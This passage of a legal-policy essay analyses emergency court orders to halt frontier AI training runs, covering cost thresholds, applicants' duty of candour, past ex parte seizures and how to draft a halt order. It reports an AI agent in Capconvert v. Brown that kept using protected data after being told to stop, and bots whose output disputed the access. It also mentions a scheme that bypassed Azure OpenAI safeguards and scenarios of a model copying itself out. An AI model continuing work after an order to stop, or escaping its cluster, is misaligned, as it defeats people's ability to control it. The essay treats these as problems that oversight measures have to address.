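So far the calculation compares issuing an order with not issuing one. It leaves out the judge's option to wait and hear both sides in 48 hours.

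Acting at once helps only if the breach is real and would do its harm before the hearing. Suppose that a real breach has a 20% chance of doing so, and that the hearing will reach the right answer. The chance that an immediate order prevents the harm is then 10% × 20%, or 2%. There is a 90% chance that it costs an innocent developer $9.6 million. Acting at once is better than hearing the developer first only when

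0.02 × harm > 0.9 × $9.6 million

which means a harm of more than $432 million.

In a hypothetical set of fifty such alarms, forty-five are false and five are real, and only one of the real ones involves harm that would occur before the hearing. Halting all fifty runs immediately costs innocent developers 45 × $9.6 million, or $432 million, to stop that one early disaster, since the hearing would have stopped the other four anyway.

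A case may be strong enough to justify an order but too weak to justify one without notice. Suppose the inspectorate expects a real breach to do $200 million of damage. A judge whose only choices were a two-day halt and no halt at all should order the halt, because the damage is more than twice the $86.4 million required. But $200 million is less than half the damage that would justify skipping the hearing, so a judge who can hear the developer on Monday should wait until then.

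The assumption that the hearing will reach the right decision favours the inspectorate. If the judge at the hearing misses a quarter of real breaches, those runs start again and do their harm two days late. The early order then prevents less harm, and the threshold rises from $432 million to $576 million.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how large the harm has to be when one input changes and the others stay the same.

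| Input changed | 14-day halt instead of none | Two-day halt instead of none | Halting before a hearing in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $605 million | $86.4 million | $432 million |
| Chance of being right: 5% | $1.28 billion | $182 million | $912 million |
| Chance of being right: 25% | $202 million | $28.8 million | $144 million |
| Chance that a real breach does harm before the hearing: 5% | $605 million | $86.4 million | $1.73 billion |
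| Price per accelerator-hour: $2.74 | $829 million | $118 million | $592 million |
| Price per accelerator-hour: $6.75 | $2.04 billion | $292 million | $1.46 billion |

The $2 price is too low for late 2026. Chip rents rose during the year while the price of using AI models fell (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026). In mid-October companies were paying $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A frontier run would probably use newer chips such as the B200, which rented for $6.75 an hour in early September (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026).

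These prices change. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in the weeks before it was published. Over a longer period, the H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. A law on emergency halts should therefore refer to current prices rather than fix a number. Price is still the least troublesome input, because a judge can look it up and is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of three or four, while estimates of the harm could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

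Rent is also a rough measure of what a developer loses. A developer loses less than the rent if it can switch the idle chips to other work, but may lose far more if the halt delays a product. An extra loss of $20 million a day (again assumed) would raise the threshold for skipping the hearing from $432 million to about $2.2 billion.

An emergency order could bankrupt a small company. In *American Hospital Supply*, the trial judge heard both sides and restrained the stapler manufacturer one day after the distributor asked him to. The manufacturer dismissed its employees and was in receivership within a week. Posner doubted that the court orders had caused its bankruptcy, because it was already in serious financial trouble and had not asked the trial judge to lift the injunction. But he accepted that a judge should count the risk of pushing a company into bankruptcy. An AI start-up that has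 borrowed money to rent a cluster for one month could face the same risk.

An earlier hearing does not necessarily make an order without notice easier to justify. Suppose the developer can join a call in three hours instead of 48. Halting the run until the call then costs only $600,000, but there is less time for anything to go wrong. If the danger is spread evenly over the two days, the cost and benefit of the halt shrink by the same proportion, and the threshold is still $432 million. If stopping and restarting the run adds a fixed $2 million, the threshold for a three-hour halt rises to nearly $1.9 billion.

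### When only one side supplies the numbers

The inspectorate supplies the 10% estimate and has an obvious reason to choose a higher figure. If it had said 25%, a harm of $144 million would have been enough for the judge to skip the hearing. Even an honest inspectorate may overestimate, because its staff have been looking at the alarming lines all night and have heard no other explanation.

The easiest way to correct for one-sided evidence is to telephone the developer. If the developer's engineers can quickly show what really happened in two-thirds of false alarms, and no developer can explain away a real breach, the call rules out thirty of the fifty alarms. The remaining twenty include the five real ones, so each has a 25% chance of being a breach. An inspectorate with a good case should therefore want the developer on the call, since an immediate halt is much easier to justify when the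 developer has no answer. This calculation assumes that the inspectorate already has an order protecting the logs and weights.

### Harms too large to weigh

Applicants in AI cases may say that the harm is human extinction. If a judge values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A two-day halt costing $9.6 million would then be worthwhile if it had even a one in eight billion chance of preventing extinction. No developer could prove that the chance was smaller, so the judge would have to grant every request.

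In a similar case, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked a US court for an injunction because they feared the collider would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not have to weigh that harm against a delay in physics research. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) warns that the usual analysis of preliminary injunctions "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is that large, and that a judge may soon have to weigh such harms in another case.

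One reply is that the judge should require a minimum amount of evidence about the particular run before considering how bad the harm could be. A general argument that advanced AI might kill everyone applies to every frontier run at any time. If it justified halting this run, it would justify halting all of them permanently, and that is a decision for a legislature. The inspectorate should have to show something that sets this run apart, such as a log entry of the system trying to reach an outside server.

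The developer can cite enormous numbers too. It could say that the model will speed up cancer research and that a two-day delay will cause thousands of deaths. A judge should demand the same kind of specific evidence for that claim.

The drawback of a minimum threshold is that a judge who requires at least a 10% chance of a breach will refuse to act on a 5% chance of a catastrophe. Cheaper orders partly solve this problem. Suppose that disconnecting the cluster from the internet for two days costs the developer $200,000 and would prevent the same harm as a full halt. On the original assumptions, a judge could order that before a hearing if the harm exceeded $9 million. The evidence threshold could therefore be low for an order to disconnect the cluster and considerably higher for an order to stop the run.

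### People who are not in the case

Posner allowed judges to add harm to third parties, but nobody on a call between a judge and the inspectorate has much reason to mention the developer's customers. An order against a single training run hardly affects them, since existing models stay available. But if the order also takes a chatbot offline, and ten million people would each value a day's use at 50 cents, the cost of the halt roughly doubles and the threshold for skipping the hearing rises to $882 million. An average also understates the loss to the people who depend on the service most.

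Competitors also affect the calculation. If customers move to a rival for two days, the developer loses money but the public may lose very little. The halt also prevents less harm if a rival is about to do the same dangerous thing. If there is an even chance that another company will cause the same disaster anyway, halting this run prevents half as much expected harm, so the disaster would have to be twice as large to justify the halt. The inspectorate is unlikely to raise this, so the judge should ask about it.

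### Evidence that could be ready by 05:00

The inspectorate will probably get the log before any other evidence. A training log is a record that software writes during a run, with times, job names, measurements and errors. An extract can be genuine and still mislead, because somebody chose which lines to send. The lines may come from a rehearsal on a few dozen chips, or from a job that an engineer named "self-improvement" as a joke. If AI agents write their own progress notes, an entry about improving a successor model may be wrong. The inspectorate can ask its source for the hours before and after the extract. It can also compare the times with records outside the developer's control, such as a cloud company's.

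Electricity readings are harder to fake. At full load, 100,000 H100 chips use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and the power company may be able to read the meter remotely. High consumption shows that the chips are busy, but not what they are doing. They could be answering customers' questions or running dummy calculations, which some operators use to keep demand steady. Power readings are most useful for checking a limit on total computing, because they help an expert work out the most that the cluster could have done, but they provide almost no evidence about automated self-improvement.

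An employee of the developer can explain what the log means. In the US, she can sign a statement under penalty of perjury without waiting for a notary. But she may have seen only her own part of the run, be repeating what a colleague told her, or have a grudge against her manager. The judge should ask how she knows each fact and what she would have expected to see if the run had been lawful.

A second piece of evidence strengthens a case only if it and the first could not both be wrong for the same reason. If an engineer who knows nothing about the leaked log independently reports the same breach, and such a report is three times as likely when the breach is real, the chance of a breach rises from 10% to 25%. If the engineer is the person who leaked the log, her statement may help explain the log, but it adds much less to the probability of a breach. An inspectorate that withholds its source's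 name should at least tell the judge whether the log and the statement came from the same person.

### A technical adviser on call

A court could keep a list of independent engineers who take turns being available at night to help judges read the logs. The engineer on duty would read the extract before the 05:00 call and tell the judge whether an ordinary run could have produced it, what this run could do before Monday, and whether a smaller measure, such as disconnecting the network, would be enough.

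If the adviser recognised half of the false alarms and never dismissed a real one, the threshold for acting before the hearing would fall from $432 million to $216 million. But advisers will also dismiss some real breaches. If they dismissed one in five, the threshold would be $270 million, and the judge would let the runs with dismissed breaches continue until the hearing.

The court has to prepare the list of advisers in advance. US federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but the usual procedure gives both sides a say in the choice, which is impractical at 04:00. Neutral advisers will be hard to find, because many of the people who can read a frontier developer's logs work or have worked for one, or own shares in one, and others belong to groups that campaign against the companies. Advisers should declare these connections when they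 join the list, so that the clerk can skip anyone with ties to the developer, its competitors or the inspectorate.

The adviser should explain the evidence and leave the decision to the judge. In 1998 a federal appeals court cancelled a trial judge's order that had handed much of a dispute between the US government and Microsoft to the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

The judge should also put the adviser's advice in writing and send it to the developer with the order. If the adviser thought that a log entry could only mean self-improvement, one of the developer's engineers might be able to disprove that in ten minutes, but only if she knows the adviser said it.

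## The applicant's duty to disclose, and what happens when it fails

If the developer is not on the 05:00 call, the inspectorate's lawyer has to tell the judge what the developer would have said. Lawyers don't usually have to do this. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* deals with a lawyer who asks a doctor to support a client's claim for disability benefits, and the doctor writes back that the client is not disabled. The lawyer does not have to show the judge that letter. In most lawsuits the opponent can look for such evidence, and in a benefits hearing the judge can investigate, but a judge on a 05:00 call can rely on neither.

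### Where the duty comes from

English judges were already enforcing the duty of candour in 1850, but the case lawyers usually cite is from 1917. Princess Edmond de Polignac asked a court to stop the Kensington tax commissioners from taxing her, and her sworn statement was misleading about her ties to London. In a passage the legal AI company Alexi quotes, Viscount Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, held that a court misled in this way should "refuse to proceed any further with the examination of the merits". The princess lost without a ruling on whether she owed the tax. The case is still the authority on applications without notice, according to ICLR's *Duty of material disclosure and without notice applications*.

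Seventy years later, the Court of Appeal set out the duty in more detail in *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988). Robbers had stolen gold bullion worth about £25 million at Heathrow Airport. The company that lost the gold obtained an injunction, without notice, to stop nine defendants from disposing of property it linked to the gold.

The judges held that an applicant must disclose every fact that matters to the decision, and the court decides which facts matter. The applicant must also make proper inquiries first, so it can breach the duty by omitting a fact it didn't know but should have found. How much it must inquire depends partly on how severely the order would affect the respondent and how much time the applicant has. The inspectorate has three hours in the middle of the night, so no court would expect a full investigation. But it wants to idle 100,000 accelerators, so it should check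 the extract as far as that time allows.

In a ruling quoted in RPC's *Full and frank disclosure means more than just putting relevant matters*, an English court said that the applicant must point out the main features of the evidence or law that could undermine its case. Handing over the documents is not enough. The DIFC Courts (2026), which hear commercial disputes in Dubai, accepted that one applicant had left out an earlier judgment by accident, but still found the applicant at fault because the judgment was available at the time. By this standard, the inspectorate would have to tell the judge if its lawyers doubted that the limit on self-improvement was legally binding.

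The American duty is narrower. It comes from Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, which individual states adopt, as the Nebraska Judicial Branch did. A lawyer who appears without the other side must tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows, "whether or not the facts are adverse". *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge is otherwise "wholly dependent" on that lawyer for the facts. Because the rule covers only what the lawyer knows, an agency could in theory keep its lawyer ignorant of an unfavorable test result. A law on AI halts should therefore put the duty on the agency itself and extend it to whatever proper inquiries would have revealed.

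In arbitration, Article 17F of the UNCITRAL Model Law requires a party seeking a preliminary order to disclose everything likely to be relevant to granting or keeping it. The duty continues until the respondent has had a chance to present its case. If the source rang at 09:00 to say that the extract came from a test cluster, the inspectorate would have to tell the arbitrator. The *Hong Kong Arbitration Ordinance* gives this article the force of law. The ICC's rules lack such a duty, so an AI contract that relies on them should add one.

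### What the inspectorate would have to tell the judge

In the invented case, the inspectorate should disclose at least the following:

- Innocent readings of the log, such as a rehearsal on a few dozen chips.
- Where the extract came from, who chose the lines, and whether the source has a grudge against the developer.
- The inspectorate's own estimate that the allegation is 90% likely to be false.
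- Tests that the model passed, especially any test for the danger the inspectorate now fears.
- The developer's past openness. In *Brink's Mat*, the applicant wrongly left out how frank one respondent, Stephen Kay, had been with its loss adjusters, who were investigating on its behalf.
- The inspectorate's own delay. If it had seen a similar extract three weeks earlier, the judge might doubt that the harm was immediate, as a judge did when xAI waited nearly three months to challenge Minnesota's law.
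- Any commercial interest. A rival developer that applies for a halt may gain customers from it, and an inspectorate's engineer may own shares in a rival.
- Cheaper measures that might work, such as disconnecting the cluster from the internet, and any customers whom the order would affect.

It is less clear whether an applicant must disclose allegations against itself that it disputes. The respondents in *Astor v Pliego* complained that the applicants had not disclosed allegations about the applicants' own integrity and finances, which could bear on their ability to pay compensation if the orders were wrong. The High Court found no breach, and the respondents appealed, according to Mondaq's *Without notice applications full and frank disclosure after Astor v Pliego*. An inspectorate would be wise to say how much it could pay, since a mistaken two-day halt could cost the developer $9.6 million.

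A neutral technical adviser might notice innocent explanations for the log entries that the inspectorate had missed, but would not know about the earlier extract or the engineer's shares.

### Losing an order that was deserved

An English court can set an order aside for a breach of the duty even if the applicant had a good case. In *Brink's Mat*, Lord Justice Balcombe reasoned that this takes away an advantage the applicant obtained improperly and deters other applicants from breaching the duty.

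Balcombe also warned that the rule must not become "an instrument of injustice". The court kept the injunction in that case because the omission was innocent and the first judge would have made the same order immediately had all the facts been disclosed. Lord Justice Slade complained that respondents with little hope of winning on the merits were rushing to allege non-disclosure on slender grounds. Three 2025 cases discussed in Farrer & Co's *Full and frank disclosure* suggest that English courts have since become less tolerant of lapses.

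Lifting the order as a sanction suits a dispute over money better than a dangerous training run. When a court lifts a freeze on gold-robbery profits, the careless applicant bears the loss, but if it lets a dangerous run continue because the inspectorate hid a test result, the harm falls on people who hid nothing. The judge should be able to make a fresh order on the full facts and punish the inspectorate in some other way. But an inspectorate confident of keeping its halt has less reason to be candid, so the other punishment has to be severe.

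For a very short halt, the penalty for failing to disclose would have to go beyond setting the order aside. By the time a judge discovers on Monday that the inspectorate misled the court, a 48-hour order has nearly run out, so the inspectorate loses almost nothing if it is set aside.

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission obtained an order without notice freezing the assets of DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency business in Utah, after telling the judge that the defendants were moving money abroad. The judge later found that the agency had made false and misleading statements, lifted the freeze, and in 2024 ordered the agency to pay about $1.8 million of the defendants' legal costs. An inspectorate that risked a similar penalty would probably check its claims more carefully before applying for an order to halt AI work.

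### Microsoft and No-IP

Candour does not help much when the applicant honestly misjudges what the order will do. In June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a service run by Vitalwerks. No-IP lets people reach a home computer or camera under a fixed name even when its internet address changes. Criminals were using some of those names to control malicious software, which Microsoft said had infected more than 7.4 million Windows machines.

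Paganini (2014) reports in *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected* that the court granted the order on 26 June. Microsoft carried it out on 30 June without warning Vitalwerks. Lemos (2014) explains in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that Microsoft planned to filter out the malicious traffic and let the rest through. When the filtering failed, nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover*.

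Microsoft told the judge that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm" because it had no known income from the free service. A reader quoted this passage from the application in a comment on DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014). Microsoft may well have believed it, but Vitalwerks could have corrected it in a short phone call. An English court might have found a breach of the duty to disclose, since a proper inquiry would have covered how many people used the domains and whether Microsoft's servers could handle their traffic.

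Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, though the last users waited nearly a week. The two companies settled in July and agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. Microsoft admitted that Vitalwerks "was not knowingly involved", the digital rights group EFF reported. In the joint statement, No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, Microsoft blamed the outages on a "technical error". EFF strongly criticised the seizure but accepted that shutting down the criminal networks had left the internet better off.

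Microsoft had a good reason not to warn the criminals, who could have moved to other domains, but a much weaker one for not warning Vitalwerks. Microsoft thought Vitalwerks had done too little about abuse, but it was an established American business, and the judge could have heard it privately in the four days between the order and the seizure. An inspectorate that wants a cloud provider to cut off a suspected developer should speak to the provider first, because the provider knows who else uses the same machines.

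### The Schedule A cases in Chicago

Orders without notice went wrong on a much larger scale in trademark cases. A brand owner sues many online sellers, mostly in China, for selling fakes, and lists them in a sealed attachment called Schedule A. *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* (Goldman, 2023) reports that the judge usually grants a TRO on the brand owner's evidence alone, and that Amazon or another marketplace then often freezes each seller's whole account, including money and goods unrelated to the claim. Many sellers learn of the lawsuit only then, and some settle because they cannot afford to wait.

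Goldman, in *The “SAD” Scheme*, estimates that brand owners had filed 7,700 of these cases by 7 June 2025, against more than 1.5 million defendants, or almost 200 per case. About 88% of the cases were in the Chicago area. Goldman openly opposes the practice and once filed a declaration supporting a defendant's request for legal fees. Sealed lists also make the cases hard to count. But a judge of the Chicago court who searched its dockets by Goldman's method found hundreds or thousands pending.

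The brand owners do have a real problem with counterfeiting. Quinn (2026), in *Schedule A Litigation Is Not the Problem*, argues that stopping online counterfeiters is worse than whack-a-mole, where the mole at least gets hit. US officials seized 32.3 million counterfeit and other infringing products in 2024.

That judge, John Kness of the Northern District of Illinois, paused all his new Schedule A cases. He then refused an order to the owner of the Royal Enfield motorcycle brand, which had sued fifty sellers, in *Eicher Motors Limited v. The Partnerships and Unincorporated Associations* (2025). He pointed out that Rule 65 requires specific facts, but the company had offered a general claim that "counterfeiters like Defendants" tend to hide. He had never seen a Schedule A case with specific facts about the harm each defendant would cause.

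Kness also noticed that secrecy makes little sense if the aim is to stop the sales, because a seller has to hear about an order before obeying it. Secrecy mainly helped the brand owners freeze money. An AI developer likewise has to learn of a halt before it can stop the run, so the applicant should explain what the developer could do with a few hours' warning that it could not do afterwards.

Other judges became stricter too. Fackrell, in *Schedule A*, reports that Judge Daniel found "no competent evidence" that the sellers in one case would destroy evidence or hide assets. Judge Daniel admitted that the court's past practice "may have created a false sense that such allegations are acceptable". In July 2025 Judge Ellis dismissed a plaintiff's patent claims to punish a pattern of misrepresentations, according to Chicago IP Litigation. In January 2026 the court penalised a leading Schedule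 A law firm for manoeuvring to get a favourable judge, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme* (2026).

In August 2026 the court's chief judge, Virginia Kendall, issued standing rules for Schedule A cases on her own docket. A brand owner now has to link each seller to a recent sale and give facts showing that warning the seller would probably lead to hidden assets or lost evidence. It must normally post a $10,000 bond for each defendant, or $2 million for a list of 200. Kendall will not bind a marketplace such as Amazon without giving it a hearing. *Judge Kendall Adopts and Enforces a SAD Scheme Standing Order* (Goldman, 2026) welcomes most of these rules but criticizes as weak some of the evidence Kendall accepts for linking sellers together.

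A judge who hears only the applicant can miss important facts. According to JD Supra, one plaintiff was already suing a seller called Ya Ya in California when it named two Ya Ya affiliates on a list of defendants in Chicago and obtained an order without notice. The plaintiff could hardly have claimed that Ya Ya was impossible to find.

The other concerns Amazon, which asked in October 2026 to pause court-ordered transfers in more than a dozen cases (Law360, *Amazon Flags Possible Abuse In Chicago 'Schedule A' Suits*). Amazon suspected that people were using lawsuits to extract money it had frozen for other reasons. It later told the judge about videos in which an operator in China described doing this (Law360, *Amazon Says Chinese Videos Reveal TM Suit Payout Scheme*). If Amazon is right, the brand owner and the seller may sometimes have been working together, and only an outsider had any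 reason to tell the court.

### Seizures that worked

Microsoft continued to seize websites after No-IP, with much better results. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes one case, a suit filed in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. They had allegedly used stolen keys to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and built tools to bypass its safeguards. Their customers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

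Microsoft filed the case under seal and obtained a TRO that let it take over the one website named in the complaint, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also let Microsoft gather evidence quickly and preserve what was on the group's other servers. The court unsealed the complaint in mid-January, and Microsoft later named developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

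Microsoft discovered the abuse in July, five months before it sued, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. Such a delay would badly weaken a claim that there was no time for a hearing. It does less to weaken a claim that the respondents would move the website if warned, because that risk is the same in December as in July. An applicant should tell the judge about the delay in either case.

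In September 2025, Microsoft used a New York court order to seize 338 websites linked to RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for stealing passwords (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft itself is the main source for these successes. People who run a criminal service seldom come to court to complain, so their silence is weak evidence that the orders harmed nobody else. The lack of complaints is still some evidence, because lawful users do complain, as No-IP's customers did in angry posts by the next day.

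### What distinguished the good orders from the bad

| | No-IP | Schedule A cases | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | An established company and the criminals using its service | Often hundreds of online sellers | Ten unidentified people |
| Case for secrecy | Strong against the criminals, weak against the company | The same general claim about every seller | Strong: the operators could move the site and delete evidence |
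| What the order disrupted | 23 domains that millions of lawful users shared | Often whole accounts, including lawful goods | One website central to the scheme |
| Correction | Domains returned from the second day | Often none before a settlement or default | No mistake is publicly known |

The Azure order was narrow enough that a mistake would probably have affected few outsiders, and an order to preserve a developer's logs is similar. Halting one training run would harm an innocent developer far more than losing a website would. An order that took a popular chatbot offline would be closest to No-IP, and a judge should be very reluctant to make one without hearing the company.

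Microsoft could not telephone the people involved because it did not know their names. An applicant who wants to halt a leading developer's training run knows whom to call, so it cannot give the same reason for failing to do so.

The danger of repeating Schedule A is greater if someone steals a model's weights and hundreds of people post copies. A developer could list them all in one complaint and ask for an order against everyone listed. Some might be sharing a different model, or one they had a licence to share. The applicant should have to show that each person's file matches the stolen one, which a computer can check in minutes by comparing the files' digital fingerprints.

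Judges in Chicago also became used to granting the same request. Judges could similarly get used to granting requests from an inspectorate that raised fifty alarms a year, especially if it usually sounded sincere and always used the same template. Each application should therefore state how many halts the inspectorate has already obtained and how many of the halted runs turned out to be lawful.

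## Writing the order and protecting the developer against loss

If the judge on the 05:00 call orders the run halted, an engineer on the night shift will have to carry out the order, probably before any of the developer's lawyers has read it. The inspectorate brings the draft order, so the judge has to catch the mistakes the developer would have caught.

Rule 65(d), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires an injunction or restraining order to give its reasons, state its terms specifically and describe "in reasonable detail" what the party must do or stop doing. The order may not describe those acts by referring to the complaint or another document. This requirement suits an order to halt AI work, because the engineer who carries it out will not have the complaint.

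The order also binds the developer's staff and lawyers and anyone else who actively works with them, such as a cloud company that helps continue the run. They are bound once they know about the order. Formal delivery is unnecessary, so a telephone call can be enough.

### What to stop

A judge can often deal with the danger without stopping the run, for example by barring only its extension. The developer could then finish the run as planned on its current chips, but could not add chips, lengthen the run or start a new one from its weights. This works well if the run is approaching a limit on computing power, but it is useless if the system in training is already dangerous.

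| What the order forbids | Cost in idle chips over two days | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting logs or moving the weights | Almost none | Evidence or weights may disappear |
| Extending the run or starting another from its weights | None until the planned end of the run | The run is approaching a limit |
| Network connections from the run to outside computers | $200,000, as assumed earlier | The system may try to copy itself |
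| The named run | $9.6 million | Further training is itself dangerous |
| All training on five clusters of the same size | $48 million | There is evidence about all five |

The order should give the engineer time to save a checkpoint (a copy from which training can resume) before she stops the run. An order to stop "immediately" would force her either to lose all training since the last checkpoint or to disobey the judge for several minutes while she saves a new one. If the last checkpoint is an hour old, stopping without saving wastes 100,000 accelerator-hours, or about $200,000 at the assumed price. A new checkpoint is also useful evidence, because experts can test the model as it was when the halt began. If the inspectorate fears that the system will copy itself, the engineer should cut its outside connections before she starts saving.

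The developer also needs permission to shut down safely. Dropping the cluster's whole load at once could disturb the local power grid, and cooling has to continue for a while after the chips stop. Security work should continue too, since a ban on "any change to the cluster's software" would stop the developer from fixing a vulnerability that someone was using to steal the weights.

Hospitals and other customers may depend on older models that run on the same cluster. Nobody on the call is likely to have a list of them, so the order should let the developer keep running every model it has already released. The exception must not cover the disputed model, or the developer could release it to a few customers and call that an existing service.

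Finally, the order should identify the people who will receive it. The company's registered address is little use outside office hours, so the inspectorate needs the telephone number of the engineer in charge of the cluster at the time, and a lawyer's email address. The engineer must be able to check that the call is genuine, because a rival or a criminal could phone with a fake court order. A case number and the court clerk's telephone number would let her do so in a few minutes.

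### A weak clause and a better one

An inspectorate in a hurry might ask the judge to sign this:

> The Respondent shall immediately cease all training and development of advanced AI, including automated self-improvement as described in the Complaint.

The engineer cannot tell from this which of the company's jobs to stop. "Development" might include writing code or testing a finished model for safety. The two sides disagree about whether the run involves "automated self-improvement", so a developer that sincerely thinks it does not could leave the run going. The reference to the complaint also breaks Rule 65(d).

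A better version, with invented names and dates, would be longer:

> 1. By 06:00 Pacific time on Saturday 6 February 2027, the Respondent shall stop the training run that its job scheduler lists as "R-17", on the cluster at 400 Mill Road, Mesa, Arizona ("the Run").
> 2. The Respondent shall first disconnect the Run from all computers outside the cluster. It shall then save one checkpoint, if it can do so by 06:00. It may reduce the cluster's power in steps.
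> 3. The Respondent shall keep that checkpoint and all logs of the Run unaltered, and shall not copy the Run's weights to any computer outside the cluster.
> 4. The Respondent shall disable every automatic restart, scheduled job and software agent that could resume the Run or start another run from its weights, on this cluster or elsewhere. It shall end their processes and withdraw their access keys. Instructing an agent to stop is not enough.
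> 5. An engineer shall check at 06:30, and every four hours afterwards, that nothing has restarted, and shall record each check.
> 6. The Respondent may continue to run models that it released before this order, install security fixes, and operate cooling, power and fire systems. This paragraph does not permit any use of the Run's weights.
> 7. If the Respondent cannot comply in time, or if complying would endanger anyone, its duty engineer shall telephone the court's duty clerk at once.
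> 8. The Applicant shall read this order by telephone to the Respondent's duty infrastructure manager and email it to the Respondent's general counsel.
> 9. This order ends at 06:00 Pacific time on Monday 8 February 2027.

An engineer could follow this draft order and know when she had finished. Its weakest point is its reliance on the name "R-17". If the inspectorate has misread the log, the order may stop the wrong run or none at all, so the draft should also give the run's start date and the number of chips it uses. The developer could not avoid the order by renaming the run, because paragraph 4 covers any run that starts from the same weights.

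Drafters can borrow from the real order against Xuechen Li, the engineer who left xAI for OpenAI. xAI's lawyers drafted U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), and Judge Rita Lin signed it with changes, which is why the title still includes "Proposed". The order gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts, and allowed him to get new ones if he moved nothing over from the old ones. It listed ways he might destroy evidence, and it expired at 9:00 p.m. on a stated day.

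Other parts of the order would be poor models for an AI halt. One clause forbade Li to violate "any terms" of his employment agreement, so he had to read the agreement, which he was to receive with the order, to know what he could not do. Another barred him from generative AI work for any competitor until the order expired or xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, so xAI could decide whether the ban ended early. An applicant, especially a rival, should not have that power over a developer's training run.

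### Agents that keep working after the order

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the better draft respond to a problem that a federal court in San Francisco dealt with in July 2026. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, the search marketing agency Capconvert accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of using its secrets to build a competing business, Signyl. Capconvert soon obtained a TRO, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The order barred Brown and Signyl from using Capconvert's information, or any bot or AI agent that they had "developed, trained, or prompted" with it.

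Brown said he then told his agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS", meaning its scheduled jobs. The agent kept using Capconvert's data. Brown attributed this to a "background process remaining alive" and argued that the continued use was not his own.

On 28 July a magistrate judge found that Brown and Signyl had violated the TRO. The judge held that the distinction between Brown's actions and his agent's "rings hollow", because the TRO required him to stop using such agents altogether. Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person". The judge was not persuaded, because Brown was making a technical argument about how he had complied and had apparently not asked an expert whether his method would work.

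The court record suggests that Brown had trouble controlling his agents more than once. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets*, reports that the record includes what appears to be a prompt warning an agent that it had broken "the most important rule you have" on 26 February. Another bot produced text disputing that any trade secrets had been accessed. A court should not rely on either bot's text as evidence of compliance. Records from outside the agent, such as a server's list of who opened which file, are much better evidence.

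A frontier training run can also resume without anyone intending it. Chips and servers fail often in a large cluster, so developers normally use software that restarts an interrupted run from its last checkpoint. This software may restart a run ten minutes after an engineer stops it. AI agents that plan experiments and launch jobs could restart the run on a different cluster. The order therefore has to require the developer to prevent both the software and the agents from starting jobs, and someone has to check that this worked.

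Faegre Drinker recommends that applicants use wording like Capconvert's, which covers any agent that a party developed, trained or prompted with the protected information. That was reasonable for Signyl, which had no clients. When the court granted a preliminary injunction in May, it asked "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" In an order against a leading AI developer, the same wording could cover every coding agent that had read the disputed run's logs, including some that the engineers might need to carry out the halt.

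An order should also define "agent" by describing what the agent in question does, because the law may treat two agents differently depending on how they work. In March 2026 a federal court in California found that Perplexity's shopping agent may have broken the law by entering Amazon customers' accounts, even with the customers' permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The appeals court later ruled on the injunction in that case and left open the possibility that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a website's servers, could still create liability, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

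A developer that tries hard to comply and narrowly fails has some protection. The *Cardflex Contempt Order* (2026), from an FTC case in Nevada, sets out the usual approach. Once the applicant proves a violation, the respondent must show why it could not comply. It has a defence if it made every reasonable effort and achieved "near-total compliance". A developer with a record of each check would be in a much better position than Brown.

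### The bond

A mistaken halt costs the developer money, even if the judge words the order well. US law deals with this mainly through Rule 65(c), which lets a court issue a restraining order or preliminary injunction only if the applicant gives security. The court sets the amount it considers proper to cover the costs and damages of a party that turns out to have been wrongly restrained.

Crouch (2026) explains in *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* that applicants rarely deposit cash. Instead, they buy a bond from a surety, usually a large insurance company, and pay a yearly premium equal to a small percentage of the bond's value. For a large bond, the surety often asks for collateral. If the developer had the right to continue its run all along, it can claim on the bond without starting a new lawsuit. The surety pays the developer, then recovers the money from the applicant.

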